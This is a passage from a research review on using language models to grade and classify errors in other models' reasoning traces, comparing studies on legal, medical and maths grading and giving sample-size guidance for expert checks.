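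Afolabi and colleagues provide some evidence that ordinary readers could benefit from such warnings. Five physicians and ten people without medical training rated the three models' answers to 30 health questions from an online forum. The physicians saw clear differences between the models and rated ChatGPT highest for accuracy and lowest for potential harm. The lay readers gave all three similarly favourable ratings. Both groups were small, and the lay readers scored trustworthiness and ease of understanding rather than accuracy. Even so, the differences the physicians noticed didn't affect how much the lay readers trusted the answers.

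A taxonomy that doesn't identify causes is harder to defend when a developer uses it to decide what to fix. If 30% of errors are labeled "knowledge gaps", the developer may add medical textbooks to the training data, which will do little good if the model already had the knowledge and failed to use it. The developer could check this with much less work by running a sample of those questions with and without the relevant facts supplied.

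## How much of the review can models take over?

Reading traces takes a long time, so researchers often give part of the review to a model grader, a language model that judges another model's trace. Some graders sort errors into categories that people have defined. Others look for errors without a list of categories, or draft the categories themselves. Model graders detect flawed steps more reliably than they classify the errors.

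### Applying categories that people wrote

Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues turned a hand-built error taxonomy into an automatic grader (*Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning*, 2025). They used 175 multiple-choice questions from a textbook on US civil procedure, the rules for bringing and defending lawsuits. Each question came with the relevant law and an expert explanation of the answer. Four university students read 120 traces from four models, spending 30 to 60 minutes on each, and extended the taxonomy until they found no new types of error.

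The taxonomy has two levels, one for individual steps and one for the conclusion. An error in a step can be a misinterpretation of the law or the situation, something irrelevant, or a fact that isn't in the case. The conclusion gets a label such as "right conclusion from false premises".

The automatic grader sends each trace to OpenAI's GPT-4o several times, with separate prompts for finding any error, misinterpretations and irrelevant steps. To catch invented facts, GPT-4o writes questions about a step in response to one prompt and answers them from the text of the case in response to another. It then merges the findings in response to a last prompt. GPT-4o often confused the categories when it gave only a label, so the team made it explain each error too. The students then compared its findings with their own.

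| Steps, according to the students | Grader agreed | Grader disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| 132 with an error | 115 (87%) | 17 |
| 405 without an error | 361 (89%) | 44 |

These are good results, but the team tested the grader on the same 120 traces the taxonomy was built from. Most steps were sound, so even an 11% false alarm rate means the students saw no error in at least a quarter of the steps the grader flagged.

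In one of the paper's examples, the grader seems to have flagged an error that wasn't there. Marla has moved to Denver for a two-year course and hasn't decided what to do afterwards. A person's legal home is where they live and intend to stay indefinitely, and having no definite plans to leave is enough to meet the second condition. The model wrote that her intentions were "somewhat ambiguous", applied the rule and correctly concluded that her legal home was Colorado. The grader labelled the remark about ambiguity a misinterpretation, although the paper itself calls her plans ambiguous. The trace therefore counted as a correct conclusion from false premises.

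False alarms distort scores more when researchers score whole traces, because one wrongly flagged step can make an entire trace count as incorrect. Mishra and colleagues define *soundness* as the share of steps before the conclusion that contain no error. *Correctness* is 1 if all those steps are sound and the final answer is right, and 0 otherwise. GPT-4o's own traces had an answer accuracy of 73.7% and a soundness of 78.4%, but a correctness of 44.5%.

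If the grader wrongly flags 11% of sound steps and its mistakes are independent, a trace with five sound steps has a 44% chance of receiving at least one false alarm, which would reduce its correctness to zero. For the four models the students read, correctness was on average 12.5 points below answer accuracy in the students' labels and 27 points below in the grader's. The students covered only 30 of the questions, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but false alarms could account for much of the difference.

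Changing the model behind a grader can make the grader useless. With the same prompts, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash caught 78% of the errors in one model's traces but passed only 21% of the sound steps. A grader that flags nearly everything will catch most errors, so researchers need to report both figures.

Adding the taxonomy's error definitions to the prompts did little to improve the models' answers. The team tested two models with four prompting methods each. Accuracy rose in six of the eight comparisons and fell in two. The largest gain was four percentage points, or seven questions out of 175. Gemini 1.5 Flash's best score was 64.5% both with and without the definitions.

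### Labelling medical errors

*OpenMedEval* (Bi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used model graders on a much larger scale. It tested 172 open models on 326,100 medical questions, nearly all in Chinese. Three model graders sorted wrong answers into four categories: missing knowledge, faulty reasoning, misread instructions and invented claims. A label counted only if at least two graders chose it. Two authors with clinical backgrounds reviewed 100 random cases, and their labels matched the graders' 87% of the time.

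With 100 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the 87% agreement runs from about 79% to 92%. Corrected for chance, the agreement (kappa) would be about 0.83 if the four categories were equally common, but 0.73 if one category made up 70% of the cases and the others 10% each. The two-of-three rule leaves out cases where every grader chose a different category, and those are probably the hardest to classify. Bi and colleagues treat 87% as an upper bound. They use the labels to compare families of models and make no claim about how common each error would be in clinical use.

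García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues (2026), in *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, found much weaker agreement between two model graders, Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet. The graders applied a human-written rubric of eight failure types to four models' wrong answers on Spanish exams for specialist training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy.

On 231 errors, the two graders, Opus and Sonnet, had a kappa of 0.43 for the type of failure and 0.38 for whether following the answer could harm a patient. Opus judged 6.3% of the errors it read potentially dangerous, and Sonnet 11.7%. The two human reviewers who labelled GPT-5.2's errors on a British exam reached a kappa of 0.78, but on only 46 errors.

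Three model graders agreed more closely on a subset of 59 errors in medicine and nursing, with a kappa of 0.76. But no clinician checked the labels, so this agreement doesn't show that they were correct. Two of the graders, Opus and Sonnet, were also among the models being graded, and models from the same family may miss the same errors.

### Finding errors without a taxonomy

A grader can also search a trace for mistakes without choosing from a list. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested this on 200 solutions, whose flawed steps people had marked, to advanced competition maths problems. They scored graders by balanced F1, which is high only if a grader catches flawed steps and passes sound ones.

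OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 83.9 out of 100 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7. When Opus flagged a step, it was right 82% of the time, but it missed more than a third of the flawed steps.

The team then combined several graders into a "jury". Each grader independently read the trace and listed the errors it found, giving the step, an explanation, a severity and a supporting quotation for each. In one version, the graders discussed their findings under a moderator, another model call that was given the discussion but not the trace. Three runs of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, scored 82.3 as a jury, 13 points above the best single run. This jury cost $12.35 for the 200 solutions, compared with $79.13 for Opus alone.

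Most of the improvement came from collecting several independent readings. Pooling every flagged step without discussion did better than discussion in two of the six juries and worse in four. Requiring a majority to flag the same step caught only 38% to 63% of the flawed steps, because the graders rarely flagged exactly the same steps. A majority rule may suit category labels, as in OpenMedEval, but it discards many real errors when graders are still looking for them.

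The results were worse outside competition maths. On 1,226 long traces in science, coding and general reasoning, the gpt-oss jury scored 61.5 and GPT-5.4 scored 61.8. In Yeadon and colleagues' study, models and physicists often disagreed about the first false step. The arithmetic checker in *EngTrace* missed more than half of the false steps in solutions that reached the right answer.

These scores measure whether a grader found the right step, but a taxonomy also needs an accurate description of what went wrong. Wang and colleagues indirectly tested the descriptions written by a four-model jury. The jury read 1,920 traces on problems from AIME, a US maths competition, and flagged 877 of them. The model that wrote the traces then tried those problems again. It got 71.2% right when told only which steps were flawed, and 76.2% when it also received the explanations and severity ratings.

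This suggests that many of the explanations were useful, but it doesn't show that they diagnosed the errors correctly. The jury's instructions required graders to include the correct value or reasoning in each explanation, so some of the gain may have come from being given part of the solution.

### Grouping errors with a program

Pham, Le and Luu (2026), in *GRACE*, used models to draft the categories as well. Their questions came with passages that contained everything needed for the answer, and a step counted as an error if the passages didn't support it. The taxonomy took five stages:

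1. Ten models wrote about 160,000 traces.
2. Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from Alibaba, criticised the steps in a sample of the traces. It had no list of categories and described each error in its own words, adding one to three short tags. It flagged more than 30,000 steps.
3. Another program turned each description into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that descriptions with similar meanings had similar numbers.
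4. A clustering program grouped the embeddings. It put 86% of the descriptions into 138 clusters and left the rest ungrouped.
5. Qwen named the clusters, and the researchers merged them by hand into eight categories.

The clusters often reflected the subject of a question more than the kind of mistake. For example, mix-ups about family relationships and about places formed separate clusters, which the researchers merged into one category called "confusion". The program also put nearly all the errors of logic into one cluster, which held about 40% of the grouped descriptions. The researchers had to repeat the process for those errors with a prompt about their logical structure. This produced 53 smaller clusters, which they merged into four categories.

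Pham and colleagues then repeated the whole process with Google's Gemma 4 31B instead of Qwen. People again merged the clusters and arrived at the same eight categories, but in different proportions. The first four categories in the table concern the use of evidence, and the last four concern inference. The percentages are shares within each group of four and don't add up to 100% because some errors fit no category.

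| Category | What the step does | With Qwen | With Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groundedness violation | Makes a claim that no passage supports | 39.5% | 40.2% |
| Confusion | Attaches a fact to the wrong person or thing | 47.2% | 38.5% |
| Evidence neglect | Says that information is missing when it is there | 6.9% | 11.7% |
| Contradiction | Says the opposite of a passage | 5.4% | 5.8% |
| Rule violation | Ignores a stated condition | 27.4% | 21.1% |
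| Reversed reasoning | Swaps cause and effect, or a condition and its result | 25.7% | 16.7% |
| Overreaching claim | Concludes more than the premises support | 23.8% | 30.3% |
| Wrong argument reading | Mistakes what the argument claims | 21.7% | 29.1% |

Rule violations and reversed reasoning were the most common errors of inference when Qwen wrote the descriptions but the least common when Gemma did. A developer who used these shares to decide what to fix would set different priorities depending on which model they used for the descriptions.

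The matching categories are better evidence, but the people who merged Gemma's clusters may have known the original eight, which could have influenced difficult choices. They put one of Gemma's largest inference clusters, "false negative context claim", under "wrong argument reading". People working without the original categories might well have given it its own category. A stricter test would be to have a separate team merge the clusters without seeing the first taxonomy.

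Models also had trouble applying the finished categories. Four annotators trained on the taxonomy labelled 437 traces, chosen because model graders had disagreed about them. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.82 on whether a step was supported and 0.75 on the category. Gemini 3.1 Pro had an F1 score of 81 for spotting errors and 72 for naming them, measured against the annotators' settled labels. GPT-5.4 scored 79 and 58. The two scores average over different numbers of categories, so they are only roughly comparable, but every model without special training scored lower on naming errors than on spotting them.

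The taxonomy helped models notice errors. Gemma scored 77.5 at spotting them with the taxonomy in its prompt and 68.8 without it, and Qwen3.5-27B improved by a similar amount. A checklist had a similar effect on the scientists who tested Martin-Boyle and colleagues' schema.

### Leaving the merging to a model

Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, used a model to merge error labels into categories as well as to assign them. Their method, ErrorMap, analyzes only wrong answers. The model, gpt-oss-120b, receives the question, the reference answer if there is one, and up to three correct responses from other models. It lists what a correct solution needs, checks the wrong response against the list, and gives the first major error a short label. It then groups the labels into categories, which it revises as it processes more batches.

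ErrorAtlas is a taxonomy of 17 error categories, built from about 7,000 failures by 83 models on 35 sets of questions. The categories include "logical reasoning error" and "unit conversion error". The most common is "missing required element", at 15.6% of failures, and the paper argues that researchers have neglected it.

One of the paper's examples shows why an expert should look at that category before accepting the claim. Someone asks what Tasmar contains. GPT-4o answers that it is a brand name for tolcapone, a drug for Parkinson's disease, and explains what it does. The reference answer also lists 13 inactive ingredients, such as talc, so ErrorMap records the missing list as the model's error. A pharmacist might reasonably judge the question ambiguous.

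None of the 17 categories covers a faulty question or reference answer. The reviewing model can report that it found no error, but its prompt already states that the response is wrong. On a benchmark with as many faults as HLE-Physics, most of the taxonomy could describe mistakes that the tested models never made.

Another model, Qwen2.5-72B, did most of the checking. It was given each sampled error with its assigned category and a random alternative, and it chose the assigned category 92% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the random alternative must often have been obviously wrong. The model also accepted 91% of the individual diagnoses.

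The team also compared ErrorMap with a manual analysis of GPT-4o's errors on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of harder exam questions. The MMLU-Pro paper attributed 39% of the errors to reasoning, 35% to missing knowledge, 12% to calculation and 4% to misunderstanding the question, and left 10% as "other". ErrorMap produced five categories with broadly similar shares. That is encouraging, but similar shares don't mean that the same errors received the same labels. ErrorMap had no "other" category because its instructions forbid the model to create one.

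### What wrong answers leave out

ErrorMap analyzes only wrong answers, so it misses flawed reasoning behind right ones. In the human-labelled part of GRACE, 49.5% of the traces with an unsupported step still reached the right answer, and ErrorMap would have skipped those. The traces were deliberately difficult, and an unsupported step can be true if the model relied on outside knowledge, so this figure doesn't estimate how often right answers have bad reasoning in general.

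Reviewing only wrong answers is likely to be a bigger problem for stronger models, which give fewer of them to learn from. In the civil-procedure study, among the conclusions the automatic grader marked as faulty, the most common type for GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o was a right conclusion drawn from false premises. Weaker models more often drew wrong conclusions from false premises. False alarms by the grader probably inflated the figures for the stronger models, but a taxonomy built only from their wrong answers would leave out every case where false premises led to a right one.

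Pham and colleagues avoided the problem by giving Qwen every trace with a wrong answer, plus 2,000 traces with right answers from each model. Researchers who use ErrorMap could do the same, but they would have to change its prompt, which is written to find what made the answer wrong.

Flawed reasoning behind right answers also matters when developers use a grader to train a model. Pham and colleagues trained a small model by rewarding only right answers. Its answers improved, but the share of its steps that a model grader judged supported fell from 67.7% to 63.6%. For a second version, a grader trained on GRACE labels also rewarded supported steps. The share of supported steps rose to 74.6%, and the answers improved slightly more. The benefits were smaller for larger models.

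Part of that rise may reflect the grader's preferences. Qwen3.5-27B was one of three models that produced the labels used to train the reward, and it also graded the result. Gemma gave similar scores, but a Gemma model had also helped produce the labels. People would need to read traces from before and after the training to confirm that the reasoning had improved.

### What experts still need to check

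Models are useful for the first reading. Several model graders can read every trace, including those with right answers, and pool the steps they flag. Experts then check the flagged steps and discard the false alarms. They also need to rule out benchmark and scoring errors before anyone assigns an error category.

A clustering program can draft groups from thousands of notes, which saves a lot of reading. Experts should decide which groups to merge, then write the definitions, because the studies above show how much depends on those choices. Models can then apply the definitions to the remaining traces while experts check a sample. Experts should judge potential harm themselves, at least until a study shows that models can do this as well as clinicians.

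The sample must consist of traces that nobody used to write the categories or the prompts, and it should include steps that the grader passed. If experts read 300 randomly chosen passed steps and find no errors, the true error rate could still be about 1%, which would mean about 90 missed errors in 9,000 passed steps. Steps from the same trace often share a mistake, so taking one step from each of many traces is better than taking every step from a few.

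For the accuracy of the labels, the number of cases to check is

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²,

where *p* is the expected agreement with experts and *m* is the margin of error at 95% confidence.

| Expected agreement | Within 10 points | Within 5 points | Within 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87% | 44 cases | 174 cases | 483 cases |
| 75% | 73 cases | 289 cases | 801 cases |
| 50% | 97 cases | 385 cases | 1,068 cases |

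Those sample sizes apply to each figure the team wants to report. To measure agreement to within five points for each of four categories, assuming 87% agreement in each, experts would need to check 174 cases per category, or 696 in total. A random sample of 174 might contain only a few cases from a rare category, so the team should sample each category separately.

The checked cases can also correct the model's totals. Suppose a model labels 4,000 of 10,000 errors "knowledge gap". Experts check 250 of those and confirm 80%. They also check 250 of the other 6,000 and find that 10% are knowledge gaps. The corrected total is 3,200 + 600 = 3,800, or 38% of the errors, with a margin of about three points. If the experts had instead labelled 500 random errors without the model's help, the margin would have been about four points. They would have needed to label about 1,000 to bring it down to three.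 In this example, the model's labels roughly halve the number of errors experts have to read for the same margin.
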